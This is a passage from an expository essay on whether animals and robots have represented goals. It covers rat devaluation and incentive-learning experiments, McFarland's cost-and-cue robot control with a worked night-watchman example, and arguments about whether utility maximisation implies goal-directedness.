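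Another method is to make the action prevent the reward. Heyes and Dickinson describe a pigeon that pecked at a small visual stimulus because it had learned that the stimulus signalled food. The experimenter then arranged for any peck to cancel the food. The pigeon gradually stopped pecking. Food then followed the stimulus again, and the pigeon went back to pecking. It went through this cycle twice in 40 trials, and Heyes and Dickinson note that such cycles can often continue indefinitely.

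If the pigeon had pecked because it believed that pecking produced food, getting food without pecking should have weakened that belief. Instead, getting food this way made the pigeon start pecking again. The bird may well have expected food when it saw the stimulus, and this expectation may have made it peck. If so, a representation of the outcome caused the action without guiding it towards that outcome.

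### Does an animal have to understand causes?

The philosopher Colin Allen and the biologist Marc Bekoff thought that Heyes and Dickinson were asking too much. One example came from Hershberger's experiments, in which a chick's food bowl moved away when the chick approached and moved closer when the chick backed away. The chicks kept approaching. Allen and Bekoff suggested that they got food often enough, about 30 per cent of the time, to go on believing that approaching worked. Heyes and Dickinson replied that an occasional reward for the wrong action wouldn't explain the pigeon, which went back to pecking because not pecking had succeeded.

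Allen and Bekoff also argued that no single experiment can refute a claim about an animal's beliefs, because something else may have gone wrong. Heyes and Dickinson agreed and said they had never assumed otherwise, but they worried that appeals to an animal's evolution and natural surroundings would make such claims untestable. Natural selection makes many actions look sensible in the conditions where they evolved, whatever produces them. We have to change those conditions to find out whether the animal's own representations make an action sensible. This seems right, and it applies to McFarland's efficient animals as much as to Allen and Bekoff's clever ones.

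Seed and colleagues, who include the philosopher Peter Carruthers and Dickinson himself, raise a more troublesome objection. A lost honeybee recognises a landmark, works out the direction and distance to its hive from a map-like representation, and flies there along a route it has never taken, so habit can't explain the flight. But the bee probably doesn't represent its flying as the cause of its arrival, since it seems unlikely that bees have a concept of cause. It compares its present direction with the one it has calculated and corrects any difference. If this account is right, there may be two kinds of goal-directed behaviour, one in which the animal represents its action as a cause and one in which it doesn't need to.

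Tools create a different problem for the instrumental criterion. Someone who has no idea how a remote control works passes it, because they will soon stop pressing a button that no longer changes the channel. A person who pulls food closer with a rake, by contrast, may understand that the rake works by pushing against the food. If an experimenter arranged for the food to come closer only when the person pushed it away, their understanding of rakes might make them slow to learn this, and they would then fail the criterion.

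Dickinson responded by suggesting that the instrumental criterion should be sufficient rather than necessary. The goal criterion would remain necessary, and an action that met both would count as goal-directed. An action that met only the goal criterion could also count, but this would need further evidence about what the animal represents. The concession is sensible. Changing a bee's destination from the hive to a feeder would change the direction of its flight from wherever it was. That is closer to changing the content of a goal than anything a rat does at a lever, even though the rat more plausibly knows that its action makes a difference.

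### Tasting the food in a new state

Balleine trained hungry rats to press for pellets, then tested them when they were full, with no food delivered during the test. Rats that had already eaten the pellets on a full stomach pressed less, but rats that hadn't went on pressing much as if they were hungry. In the mid-1980s, most theories of motivation would have predicted that being full would reduce pressing straight away, even without that earlier experience.

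Likewise, rats trained when nearly full did not press more when hungry unless they had previously eaten the pellets while hungry. Heyes and Dickinson report a similar result from Dickinson and Dawson, who trained hungry rats and then made them thirsty. A sugar solution helps a thirsty rat more than dry pellets do, but the switch to thirst affected the rats' actions only if they had consumed both the solution and the pellets when thirsty. Rats that had worked for sugary drinks when very thirsty also had to try the drinks when less thirsty before the drop in thirst reduced their responding.

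Dickinson and Balleine call this incentive learning. On their account, a rat learns what a food is worth in a particular state by eating it in that state and finding how good it is, rather than working out the value from its present hunger. That value then attaches to its representation of the food. Similarly, someone who has only drunk beer on hot afternoons might order one in a snowstorm and discover only on tasting it that they enjoy it less in the cold.

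Illness appears to work in the same way. A rat that got ill after eating pellets might have learned that pellets lead to illness and inferred, without tasting them again, that pressing was a bad idea. Or the illness might have changed how the pellets would taste, which the rat could find out only by eating one. Balleine and Dickinson tested this in 1991 by making rats ill once after they had worked for sugar. The rats pressed less only if they had been allowed to taste the sugar again before the test. Experiments that pair food with illness several times, as the early ones did, provide this taste automatically, because at the second pairing the rat eats food that already disgusts it.

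Starlings may also store value separately from what they know about a reward. In a study by Pompilio and Kacelnik, which Seed and colleagues describe, starlings learned to peck a blue key when hungry and a red key when partly full. The blue key produced food after 15 seconds and the red key after 10. Given the choice, they preferred the blue key, although the timing of their pecks showed that they knew how long each delay was. Locusts also prefer odours they met when hungry, but apparently because hunger alters their odour receptors and makes them smell those odours more intensely. The two species can therefore show a similar bias for unrelated reasons, only one of which involves remembering the reward accurately.

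There are exceptions. The blog post *Incentive learning vs dead sea salt experiment* contrasts incentive learning with an experiment in which rats learned that a lever signalled a squirt of intensely salty water in the mouth, and kept away from it. When the experimenters made the rats short of salt for the first time, the rats went eagerly to the lever before they had tasted salt in that state. One way to reconcile the results is that a need can directly change how attractive a signal is, while an action performed to get something depends on what the animal has learned the thing is worth. The salt lever was only a signal, and the rats didn't have to press it.

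### Two routes to a lever press

The associative-cybernetic model, which Sanne de Wit and Dickinson discussed in a 2009 paper, combines these findings without assuming that the rat thinks in anything like sentences. The sight of the lever slightly activates the press through a habit connection. This leads the rat, loosely speaking, to think of pressing, which activates a representation of the pellets because the rat has learned that pressing produces them. That representation activates whatever value the rat has learned to attach to pellets. If the value is positive, a signal returns to the motor system and strengthens the partly active press, so that the rat performs it. The model is called "cybernetic" because of this feedback.

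A simplified version with invented numbers shows how the parts fit together. Suppose that the rat presses when the total is at least 5, where:

*total = pull of the lever + (link to pellets × learned value of pellets)*

| Situation | Pull of the lever | Link | Value | Total | Does the rat press? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| After moderate training | 2 | 1 | 4 | 6 | Yes |
| Pellets now disgust the rat | 2 | 1 | 0 | 2 | No |
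| Free pellets have removed the link | 2 | 0 | 4 | 2 | No |
| The rat is full but hasn't tasted pellets when full | 2 | 1 | 4 | 6 | Yes |
| After long training, pellets disgust the rat | 6 | 1 | 0 | 6 | Yes |

Other models locate these steps in the brain. *Goal-Directed Behavior and Instrumental Devaluation* describes one in which the basolateral amygdala and the insular cortex reactivate representations of the foods that actions produce, and these representations bias the choice of action. The model draws on experiments that identified the structures a rat needs for devaluation to change its behaviour. The prelimbic cortex is necessary for learning but not for performing the action afterwards.

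Seed and colleagues count the associative-cybernetic model as a kind of simulation, in which the animal runs through what an action would lead to before it acts. Alternatively, the animal might reason with something like propositions, inferring from "pressing causes pellets" and "I want pellets" that it should press. They suggest that the two accounts might describe the same process at different levels, but note that existing associative models can't explain some findings, including evidence of causal reasoning in rats. The simpler associative-cybernetic model seems enough to explain lever pressing.

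### Practice and habit

The table's last row shows a result Adams published in 1982. He trained some rats for 100 rewarded lever presses and others for 500, then paired the food with illness. In the test, the rats trained for 100 presses pressed less, while those trained for 500 kept pressing for food they would no longer eat. It seems that an outcome representation can control an action at first, and that the same action, in the same chamber and for the same food, can later become a habit.

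Seed and colleagues suggest that animals might repeat what has worked because this is quicker and takes less computation than evaluating the outcome each time, and is also less likely to go wrong in a stable environment. They add that when two actions earn different foods, behaviour always appears to be goal-directed. Experiments on preschool children who could earn two video clips fit this. Some had practised with both actions available and others with one at a time. When the children had seen enough of one clip, those who had practised with both actions available chose the other clip, while the rest chose both equally.

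Dickinson proposes that an animal that responds at a high, steady rate loses track of the causal link between responding and reward because it no longer finds out what happens when it doesn't respond. This would also explain why devaluation usually has more effect on rats trained on ratio schedules than on rats trained on interval schedules. On a ratio schedule, each press might have a 1 in 25 chance of a reward, so doubling the rate from 60 to 120 presses a minute doubles the rewards from 2.4 to 4.8 a minute. On an interval schedule, a reward might become available every 15 seconds on average and be delivered at the next press. An animal then gets just under four rewards a minute at either rate, so it would hardly notice that its effort mattered.

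Psychologists have had great trouble getting adults to form habits through practice alone. de Wit, Kindt and colleagues (2018), in *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits*, reported five failed attempts, although many studies have found that long training produces habits in rats. Molinero, Martínez-López and colleagues (2025), in *The degraded contingency test fails to detect habit induction in humans*, used a different test. In three preregistered experiments, people practised for up to three days, after which responding prevented the reward instead of producing it. Extra practice didn't make them slower to adjust.

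Perhaps people need more practice, or a different kind, to form habits. *A novel free-operant framework enables experimental habit induction in humans* reports a task that did produce them. It attributes earlier failures partly to the laboratory, which is unlike the places where people form habits, and partly to limiting practice to a few sessions when everyday habits take weeks or months.

Another possibility is that practice does create habits but people override them. *Naturally disengaging control to reveal habits* (2025) reports experiments in which participants had to switch between two sets of learned behaviours. Those who had practised one set for much longer were more biased towards it than moderately trained participants when they responded within about half a second to a second. At two and a half to three seconds, the difference had largely disappeared. If people need a second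 or two to take the outcome into account, a test that gives them plenty of time will not detect the habit. The same action could then be habitual or goal-directed depending on how much time someone has to respond.

Some rats may seem to press out of habit because they still want the reward. *The evaluation of devaluation* (Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues, 2026) argues that experimenters often fail to make the reward unattractive enough. In the invented model, lowering the value of the pellets from 4 to 3 gives a moderately trained rat a total of 5, so it still presses. An experimenter would call this a habit, although the rat is pressing for pellets it still quite likes.

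An animal may also dislike the food but fail to apply that knowledge. Garrett's paper, *Model based control can give rise to devaluation insensitive choice*, simulates an agent that represents outcomes and has no habits. The agent tries to infer which situation it is in, and it may treat the sessions that made it ill as separate from those in which it pressed the lever. It then keeps pressing because it expects the pellets from the lever to be fine. A rat that keeps working after devaluation is therefore much weaker evidence than one that stops, because stopping requires some representation of the food, while continuing might be due to a habit, a weak aversion or a mistaken belief about where the bad food is.

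Dividing actions into habitual and goal-directed may be too coarse. In *Reinforcer devaluation affects within-bout responses to a greater degree than bout-initiation responses*, Reed asked students to invest in two imaginary countries by pressing the space bar. Each press cost one unit of the local currency and had some chance of earning 40. The students then learned that one currency had fallen to a thousandth of its value, and continued without being told what they were earning. The first two of the six experiments had 25 students each.

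Pressing tends to come in bursts, and Reed treated any pause of more than a second as the end of one. On ratio schedules, the collapse reduced pressing within bursts but not the rate at which students started new ones. He takes this to mean that starting a burst is a habit and continuing it is goal-directed, roughly the opposite of a bird that chooses a drink and then walks to the pond out of habit. But the students had little else to do. Some may have pressed the bar now and then out of boredom, and it would be odd to call that a habit just because the exchange rate didn't affect it.

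### More than a weight?

The experiments show that rats at least sometimes represent outcomes, and that these representations can affect what rats do. They don't refute McFarland's argument from trade-offs, because a rat that stops pressing the lever when its food becomes disgusting is behaving just as it would if its behaviour depended on a sum and one term had shrunk.

The title of a conference paper by Spier and McFarland, *Learning to do without Cognition*, suggests that they hoped to explain behaviour without cognition. On a purely motivational reading, a rat presses a lever because of learned tendencies and present needs, with no representation of food. Hunger strengthens the tendency to press, and illness weakens it. This reading does not easily explain the pole results, because hunger and illness should affect pushes to the left and to the right equally. A defender could add a tag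 to each movement, recording which taste follows it, and let the rat's present liking for that taste raise or lower the tendency. But the tag would stand for a result of the movement, and the rat would use it in choosing what to do, so it would be an outcome representation.

Incentive learning is also a problem for the view that hunger and the expected meal are separate causes of behaviour. If hunger added directly to the tendency to press, a rat that was no longer hungry should press less at once. In Balleine's experiment, it did so only if it had tasted the pellets in its new state. For these actions, hunger seems to work largely by changing the value that the rat attaches to a represented food. This only partly fits Juechems and Summerfield's proposal that values come from goals, because their agent would calculate the value of a meal from its present deficit, while the rat has to learn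 it by eating.

McFarland could accept all of this and still say that the represented food only adds weight. The associative-cybernetic model supports him, because in it the sight of the lever suggests pressing, and the represented pellets then strengthen or fail to strengthen an action already under way. The model involves no search for ways to get pellets. A representation that worked as a criterion would have to lead from the outcome to the actions that might produce it. *Motivational sensitivity of outcome-response priming* (Watson, Wiers and colleagues, 2018) reviews evidence for links in that direction, of the kind ideomotor theory relies on. But such a link could simply trigger a movement, whether or not the person wanted its effect. Devaluation shows that rats have more than triggers, because the value of the food affects what they do.

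A rat may also choose between the lever and the chain without weighing one food against the other. Seed and colleagues describe the sequential choice model, in which each option starts its own process and the first to finish controls the action. Suppose an animal responds after either 2 or 6 seconds when it faces one option alone, and after either 3 or 5 seconds when it faces another alone. When both are present, the first option wins only if its time is 2 seconds, so the animal appears to respond to it faster than usual, although it has not compared the two. Kacelnik and colleagues have found these faster responses in starlings, though other data are hard to explain with the model. If rats choose in this way, a represented food could affect how quickly a rat starts to act without the rat making the overall comparison that McFarland's second premise describes.

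The main limitation of the usual tests is that they can't distinguish a rat whose outcome representation only adds weight to an action from one that uses it as a criterion for choosing any suitable action. Both would pass, because the rats only have to do more or less of one or two practised actions in a bare chamber with no predator. The experimenter changes how much the rat wants the pellets, but doesn't change which result its representation stands for or add a new obstacle.

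Western scrub jays have come closer to taking a new action for the sake of its outcome. In an experiment by Raby and colleagues, jays learned that they would get peanuts for breakfast in one compartment and kibble in another. When they unexpectedly had a chance to store food, they put kibble in the peanut compartment and peanuts in the kibble compartment. They had never stored food in either place, so they couldn't have been repeating something that had worked. But jays may just have a habit of spreading each food around, which would lead them to avoid putting peanuts where they had already found peanuts. Seed and colleagues propose giving the jays both foods in both compartments at different times of day, for example kibble at breakfast and peanuts later in the day in one compartment, and the reverse in the other. A jay that merely spreads its food would then have no reason to prefer either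 compartment, while a jay that represents tomorrow's breakfast should store peanuts where it expects kibble in the morning.

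## Robots controlled by costs and opportunities

Experimenters have to infer from a rat's behaviour whether it represents food, but engineers can choose whether to give a robot a represented goal and can test how well it manages without one.

One way to get a household robot to deal with the dishes is to give it a planner. The planner stores a description of the goal state, in which every plate is clean and in the cupboard, along with what each action requires and changes. For example, opening the cupboard requires a free hand. The planner searches for a sequence of actions that leads from the kitchen's present state to the goal state, and the robot carries it out. This robot is goal-directed in McFarland's sense. If someone changed the stored description to "every plate on the table", the planner would find a different sequence.

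*MADbot*, a paper on a robot that generates its own goals, points out that most work on planning assumes that goals come from outside the robot. Such a robot reaches its goal and then waits for another, so it may be clever without being autonomous. In *Task-Switching for Self-Sufficient Robots*, Wawerla (2010) gives the example of the Mars rovers, which collect their own solar energy but move only when mission control tells them to. He quotes McFarland's view that an outsider can't learn enough about an autonomous agent to control it.

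The robot could instead choose the way McFarland thought animals do, by continually comparing the costs and gains of every action available at that moment and taking the best one.

McFarland and Bösser (1993), in *Intelligent behavior in animals and robots*, proposed that animals, people and autonomous robots are all control systems that have to manage several tasks. Their main example was a house-cleaning robot that washes and puts away dishes, cleans floors and windows, and recharges its battery. In a review of the book, *Tin men in pinnies* (Times Higher Education, 1995), St Johnston explains that each activity has a utility function, which gives the activity's worth in a given situation, and that the designer combines these functions into one "big goal function". The word "goal" is looser here than in "goal-directed", because the function ranks what the robot could do and needn't represent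 a clean house. The robot has to work out what to do and when, whereas a planner has to work out how to reach its goal.

### One night with a robot watchman

McFarland's 2008 book, *Guilty Robots, Happy Dogs*, develops the idea with an imaginary robot night watchman that has to identify intruders, call for help when necessary and save enough energy to work again the next night. A 2008 review in Times Higher Education describes his approach as a blend of behaviourism and economics.

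A rule that McFarland and Emmet Spier tried on real robots in 1997 shows how a watchman might decide. In Wawerla's account, the robot calculates a number for each activity and does whichever has the highest:

*pull of an activity = deficit × cue*

The deficit is how badly the robot needs what the activity provides. The cue is how good the opportunity appears from the robot's sensor readings, and it combines how available a resource is with how quickly the robot can use it. That speed can depend on tools. For example, soup is quicker to eat with a spoon than with chopsticks.

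Suppose the watchman senses how much of its battery it has used, how overdue its rounds are, a beacon on its charging dock and any unchecked doors nearby. The first two are deficits, each measured from 0 to 100. A minute of patrolling uses 2.5 per cent of the battery and makes the rounds 1 point less overdue. A minute of charging restores 1.25 per cent but makes the rounds half a point more overdue. Each minute of patrolling therefore requires two minutes of charging. Driving back to the dock takes two minutes and uses 2 per cent of the battery. At the dock, the cue is 1 for charging and 0.5 for patrolling, because few unchecked doors are in sight. In the corridors, it is 0.5 for charging and 1 for patrolling.

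| Time and place | Battery used | Rounds overdue | Pull of the dock | Pull of the rounds | What the robot does |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 22:00, dock | 0 | 80 | 0 | 40 | Starts its rounds |
| 22:20, corridor | 50 | 60 | 25 | 60 | Carries on |
| 22:36, corridor | 90 | 44 | 45 | 44 | Drives to the dock |
| 22:38, dock | 92 | 45 | 92 | 22.5 | Charges |
| 23:25, dock | 33.25 | 68.5 | 33.25 | 34.25 | Starts its rounds again |

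The robot breaks off its patrol at 22:36, when the pull of charging becomes stronger than the pull of patrolling. It doesn't resume patrolling after a minute at the dock, because the cue for charging is twice as strong there as in the corridors. It leaves when the battery is only two-thirds full, because by then the pull of patrolling is stronger. If its route had taken it past the dock at 22:20, it would have stopped to charge then, because the pull of charging would have been 50 and the pull of patrolling 30.

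The deficits and cues explain why the robot set off to recharge at 22:36, why it would have stopped at 22:20 if it had been passing the charger, and why it left before the battery was full. Someone watching at 22:36 might say that the robot's goal was to recharge. That is a harmless shorthand for the deficits and cues, but it adds nothing to the explanation.

The robot does not represent the goal of being charged. It measures its battery against a full one, so it has a reference value of a sort, but nothing in it represents the result of driving to the dock. If someone moved the beacon to a dummy dock that supplied no power, the robot would drive there and stay until its battery went flat, because the deficit and the cue would both remain high. A robot that represented being charged could detect that it wasn't charging and look for another dock.

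The numbers would differ for a real security robot. Cobalt Robotics' *Robot Charging, Dock Locations, and On Dock Behavior* explains that the company's robot keeps its cameras on and stays ready to respond while it charges, and recommends putting the dock somewhere busy, such as a front lobby. Because the robot can still do part of its job at the dock, it gives up less by charging.

### Looking ahead

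Under this rule, the robot is likely to leave for the dock later when it is further away, because the beacon is weaker there, even though a longer trip is a reason to leave sooner. If thick walls reduced the beacon's cue in the corridors to 0.2, the rounds would still outweigh recharging by 40 to 20 when the battery went flat at 22:40.

When the robot senses no dock, the cue is zero, and so is the pull, however empty the battery. Spier dealt with this by adding an "ambient cue", a small amount that keeps every cue above zero. Wawerla describes it as the robot's trust that the resource is available somewhere. The ambient cue keeps the robot looking for something it can't sense, which is one of the jobs a goal representation might do. But it is the same whether or not a dock exists, so it carries no information about one and hardly counts as a representation.

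Wawerla and Vaughan (2008), in *Optimal Robot Recharging Strategies For Time Discounted Labour*, object that the rule has no look-ahead and copes badly with the cost of switching between activities. They worked out when a robot should recharge if its work loses value the longer it takes. Their simulated robot had a battery of 2.8 ampere-hours, drew 4 amperes while working and 2 while driving, and took about 85 seconds to reach the dock. If it is going to recharge at all, it should work until it has just enough energy for the trip:

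*85 seconds × 2 amperes = 170 ampere-seconds, or about 0.047 ampere-hours*

That is less than 2 per cent of the battery. Many robots return at a fixed battery level, which is easier to program but can waste working time.

Filling the battery completely can also be a mistake. In one of their simulations, the charger supplied 2 amperes and the work lost 0.03 per cent of its value every second. For a single job starting from an empty battery, their formula gives a charging time of about 48 minutes, which leaves the battery 57 per cent full. Charging for longer would allow more work, but the delay would reduce the value of the work by more than the extra work would add.

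A designer could calculate the 2 per cent in advance and store it as a threshold. A robot that worked in many places would have to estimate how much charge it would use driving home from wherever it was, and that estimate would represent a result of driving home. So a robot without a represented goal may still represent outcomes. McFarland could accept this, because the predicted loss of charge would still be only one term in the comparison.

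Simpler rules can also do quite well. Spier and McFarland compared the cue-deficit rule with four alternatives in simulated environments that varied in how scattered the resources were and how far the robot could see. According to Wawerla, only one alternative beat it, and only in one environment, where there were many scattered resources and the robot had short-range sensors. That alternative chose the resource with the lowest calculated cost, but took the nearest one if the chosen resource was out of sight. Always going to the nearest resource also worked very well. Always serving the greatest deficit did poorly, although it was the best policy for the hungry and thirsty bird when switching had no cost.

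### Simple behaviours and traces of earlier work

The watchman compares its activities in one place, but a robot can also choose between activities without a central comparison. In behaviour-based robotics, engineers build a robot from many simple behaviours that run at the same time, each linking sensors to motors. Luc Steels built such robots in Brussels, in collaboration with McFarland. They lived in an arena with a charging station under a blue light. Boxes with lamps on top drew on the same limited supply of energy as the station. A robot could work for its energy by bumping into a box, which reduced the box's demand for a while and left more energy for charging.

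As Wawerla explains, each robot had six behaviours. One pushed the wheels towards a standard forward speed, two dealt with obstacles, one drew the robot towards blue light and one drew it towards the boxes' yellow light. The sixth slowed the wheels according to how much energy the charger could supply. At the charging station, the slowing outweighed the forward push and the robot stopped. Once its batteries were charged enough, or the boxes had drained the supply, the slowing weakened and the robot drove off. The standard speed is a set point, but no part of the robot represents a charged battery as a goal.

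Longer tasks can work in a similar way if the surroundings show how much has been done. This is called stigmergy. *Guilty Robots* quotes McFarland's definition of it as behaviour that results directly from the effects of earlier behaviour on the local environment. In 1999, Holland and Melhuish used it to make a group of robots gather scattered pucks into clusters. Under one rule, roughly, a robot carrying a puck drops it when it meets another puck. Two pucks together are easier to run into than one, so a small cluster tends to grow. The robots need no representation of a cluster or memory of where they have put anything. Wawerla mentions an even simpler version, in which robots gather boxes because they are only strong enough to push one at a time.

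A robot watchman could use the same method. If it stuck a tag on each door it checked and ignored doors with tags, it would eventually check the whole building without a map or a list. An observer would see the robot working towards a fully checked building, but the record of which doors remained would be on the doors themselves.

### Natural selection and the market

McFarland compared natural selection with a market for robots because he thought both tend to make successive designs more efficient. For real robots, "as opposed to laboratory toys", he argued that the main design features must relate to how available and accessible essential resources are. This affects the robot's sensors, how it moves and how it makes decisions. On this view, a robot watchman that recognises faces very well but often fails to find its dock is badly designed.

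In the 2008 book, McFarland imagines his robots in a market economy, where nobody buys a robot that doesn't pay for itself. He and Spier had already described a working robot's routine as a cycle of earning money, searching for energy and buying it. Suppose each cycle earns the watchman £3 but costs £4 in electricity and wear. It ends every cycle with a full battery but £1 less in its account. It can't continue like this indefinitely, just as an animal can't keep getting slightly thinner every day.

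Real patrol robots face this test. In May 2026 the city of Dublin, Ohio, ended a two-year trial of a Knightscope robot in a downtown park after less than ten months. According to a report on Slashdot, the robot had identified no criminal incidents, and a spokeswoman said it "did not fully meet our operational needs". A robot could keep its battery charged every night and still fail to meet such needs.

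One weakness in the comparison between robots and animals is that buyers pay for work, while natural selection favours whatever leaves descendants. Wawerla and Vaughan point out that an owner needn't care how long a robot lasts. If its work loses value quickly enough, as it might in a rescue, the robot should spend the energy for the trip home on the job and never return. An animal would rarely gain by doing the same before it had bred. Engineers can also foresee problems, which natural selection can't. St Johnston thought the analogy was unproductive, and wondered whether it was a veiled insult to roboticists for relying on blind trial and error.

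### Too many activities, and who sets the costs

St Johnston was also unconvinced by the house-cleaning robot. He wrote that even with four activities, the overall function was complicated and slow to calculate. McFarland and Bösser acknowledged that a robot could consider only a few activities at once, and suggested that some review procedure would shorten the list. St Johnston complained that they never explained how this procedure would work.

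Picking the activity with the highest value is easy, but working out the values is hard because they depend on what the robot is already doing. Four activities allow 12 switches from one to another, each with its own cost, and 20 activities allow 380. St Johnston saw that making the activities simpler would make this worse. "Wash the dishes" was far too hard for a robot in 1995, when computer vision couldn't reliably distinguish plates from other things in a kitchen. But dividing it into skills that a robot could manage would create many more activities to compare. Robots' vision has improved a great deal since then, but this dilemma remains.

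He also noted that the book gave no example of a real robot that supported the theory. McFarland and Spier later ran experiments that partly addressed this complaint, though their robots had only a couple of needs to balance.

Someone also has to decide how much each activity is worth. Suppose the watchman finds an open window at 22:36, and its designer has arranged for this to double the cue for patrolling. Patrolling now scores 88 and docking 45, and patrolling still scores higher when the battery goes flat four minutes later. The owner may think the extra patrolling was worth a flat battery if there is a real intruder, but it was not worth it if the wind blew the window open. A designer could make the score for docking rise steeply as the battery runs down, but how steeply depends on what the owner wants from the robot.

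Natural selection has largely set these values in animals. A robot could learn some of them, and Spier and McFarland simulated an agent that did so in a Skinner box with two devices, each producing a different resource. Spier argued that the model could explain outcome devaluation. Wawerla found the test unsatisfactory because the experimenters set one of the agent's internal values to zero instead of letting it discover that the food was bad. Such an agent would also have to keep track of which device produces which resource, so it would still need outcome representations.

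McFarland thought that a robot accountable for its own behaviour would need values of its own, and that it could learn to adjust some of them only if others were fixed. The designer would still have to choose the fixed ones.

### Ends that are several steps away

Tasks with distant steps are harder for a cost-based robot, though stigmergy helps with some of them. In the kitchen, dirty plates can prompt washing and clean plates can prompt putting away, so the robot never has to represent a full cupboard. This works as long as each step leaves something that the robot can sense and that makes the next step attractive enough.

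Suppose an electrician is going to cut the power from midnight until three. The watchman leaves its dock at 23:25 as before, breaks off its patrol at 23:49 and gets back two minutes later. By midnight it has 16 per cent of its battery, enough for about six minutes of patrol in the next three hours. If it had stayed on the dock, it would have had a full battery, enough for 40 minutes. Nothing in the building at 23:25 indicated that the power would go off. A planner with advance notice of the cut could have represented the state it needed to be in at midnight and worked backwards.

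The designer could instead add a rule that gives the dock more weight before a scheduled power cut. That would solve this problem but not others, such as keeping the corridor clear for a delivery at six. The designer has to anticipate each goal and write a rule for it, whereas a planner can take a new goal and work out the steps itself. This is a good reason to think a represented goal is useful to a robot, but it doesn't show that animals represent a goal whenever they act.

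The two methods can also work together. Coddington's *Motivations for MADbot* describes a robot whose changing drives generate goals for a planner, using a Mars rover as the example. When such a rover's need for energy becomes pressing, it could adopt the goal of having a charged battery, and the planner would work out how to achieve it. "Its goal was to recharge" would then correctly describe part of the mechanism, because replacing that goal with another would change the plan. The drives would still determine when the rover adopted the goal and whether something else displaced it.

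Many recent robots get their goals from typed or spoken instructions, such as "put the plates in the cupboard". A learned policy, usually a neural network trained on many recorded examples, turns the instruction and the robot's camera images into movements. Some systems use a separate model to divide a long job into shorter instructions. The instruction states a goal, but the network might use it either as a criterion for choosing suitable actions or merely as a trigger for a practised routine. The intervention test would help distinguish these possibilities if engineers changed only the instruction and blocked the robot's usual way of doing the new job.

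## Why behaviour alone does not reveal a goal

An engineer can open up a robot to see whether it stores a goal, but someone watching a wild bird has only its behaviour to go on, and might hope that watching for long enough will show what the bird is after.

Any record of behaviour is finite, and many goals would have produced the same record, because different goals can lead to the same behaviour in every situation so far and differ only in situations that haven't come up. Mechanisms without any represented goal could have produced it too. So we can't tell from the record alone which goal an animal or machine has, or whether it has one, and we need something else to choose between the possibilities.

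Suppose a bird has walked to the pond and drunk on each of the last ten mornings. Its goal may have been to drink, or it may have been to sit in the shade of the willow there, and it drank only because it was at the pond. If someone cuts down the willow and the bird keeps coming, we can rule out shade as the goal. But if it hasn't snowed, the bird's behaviour also fits the goal of drinking at the pond except when it snows, and however long we watch, there will be some condition we haven't seen.

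The range of possible mechanisms is just as wide. In principle, a table that lists a response to every situation could reproduce any record of behaviour. A bird with ten yes-or-no senses could be in 1,024 sensory states. If its response also depended on the four previous states, the table would need 1,024⁵ entries, or about a million billion. We can reject the table because no bird's brain could store that many entries, but observing the bird's walks would not be enough to rule it out.

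Behaviour is still evidence about goals. The devaluation experiments ruled out a simple habit in some rats, but to draw that conclusion, the experimenters had to make assumptions about what the rats had learned and what a habit can store.

### Everything maximises something

A utility function can rank outcomes as well as activities, by giving better ones higher numbers. According to coherence arguments, an agent should act as if it were maximising the expected value of some such function. Otherwise, another strategy would never do worse than the agent's own and would sometimes do better. These arguments don't establish that any sufficiently intelligent system must be pursuing a goal.

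Shah, in *Coherence arguments do not imply goal-directed behavior*, rejected this inference. He was writing about artificial intelligence, but the point applies equally to birds. Suppose we had more than a finite record, and knew what a system would do after every possible history. We could still describe it as maximising a utility function, whatever it did. If *h* is the history so far and *a* is an action, the function is:

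*U(h, a) = 1 if the system would do a after h, and 0 otherwise*

One of Shah's examples is a robot that only twitches. We can define a function that gives one point for each step that matches what the robot actually did. Over ten steps, its actual twitches score 10 and any other sequence scores at most 9, so the robot is a perfect maximiser of this function. A bottle cap lying on the ground is also a perfect maximiser of a function defined this way from its own behaviour.

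The claim that a system "maximises something" is empty. We can't write down the function it supposedly maximises until we know what the system does, so the function can't help us predict anything, and no behaviour could show that the claim was false. By contrast, if a thirsty bird walked away from every pond, that would count against the claim that it maximises its chances of getting a drink.

One might try to rescue the idea by letting utility depend only on ordinary outcomes, such as where the bird ends up. Suppose the bird walks from the pond to the hedge, from the hedge to the field, and from the field back to the pond. If each walk shows that it prefers the new place to the old one, we get:

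*U(hedge) > U(pond), U(field) > U(hedge), U(pond) > U(field)*

No three numbers satisfy all of these, so the bird seems inconsistent. But it may have drunk, rested, eaten and become thirsty again. If the outcomes include its hunger and thirst, the contradiction disappears. If they also include the date and time, no outcome occurs twice, so no sequence of walks can be inconsistent. Someone has to decide which differences between outcomes matter. *Literature Review on Goal-Directedness* describes an argument by Richard Ngo, another AI researcher, that people decide this according to what they themselves consider relevant.

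### Simple goals and useful predictions

A better reply to Shah is that a goal description counts only if it improves on a description of the mechanism. In *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior*, Ronny Fernandez suggests that it might be quicker to use or shorter. We could predict a chess program's next move by working through its code on paper, but it is much quicker to think about what we would do in its position if we were trying to win. The twitching robot can be predicted by a program that prints "twitch" again and again. A program that models the whole world and selects the action with the highest utility would be longer and predict no better, so there is no reason to attribute a goal to the robot.

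*Literature Review on Goal-Directedness* quotes a similar definition from the physicist Max Tegmark, who calls behaviour goal-oriented if its effects explain it more easily than its cause does. For example, we explain a football's flight by the kick that caused it, but we explain the kick by saying that the player wanted to score.

This deals with the trivial utility function, but it makes having a goal depend partly on who is watching. Shah responded that the best model of a laptop available to many people without technical knowledge, including some of his relatives, is that it is pursuing some goal. Fernandez's measure of length is less subjective, since changing the programming language changes the length of the shortest program by no more than a fixed amount. But that amount could exceed the length of the whole record. We can write out 200 left or right turns in 200 bits, so if two languages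 differ by up to 1,000 bits, the choice of language could determine whether a bird counts as having a goal.

If we judge goals by their simplicity, some odd rules also qualify. Shah mentions an agent that picks actions beginning with the letter A. That rule is very short, but hardly anyone would call it a goal.

An observer also has to infer both what an agent wants and how good it is at getting it from the same behaviour. Someone who loses a chess game may be a bad player trying to win or a good player trying to lose. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2017) argues that choosing the simplest explanation does not solve this problem. It conjectures that a reasonable account of what a person wants and how they plan is much more complex than the simplest account that fits their behaviour. This is plausible, because a reasonable account has to include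 the person's biases and lapses of memory, while a simpler one could say that they wanted to do exactly what they did. Part of the paper's evidence is that many people have looked for a simple method of inferring preferences and failed, which is suggestive but not a proof. In everyday life we infer what others want fairly well, probably because we assume that they are much like us.

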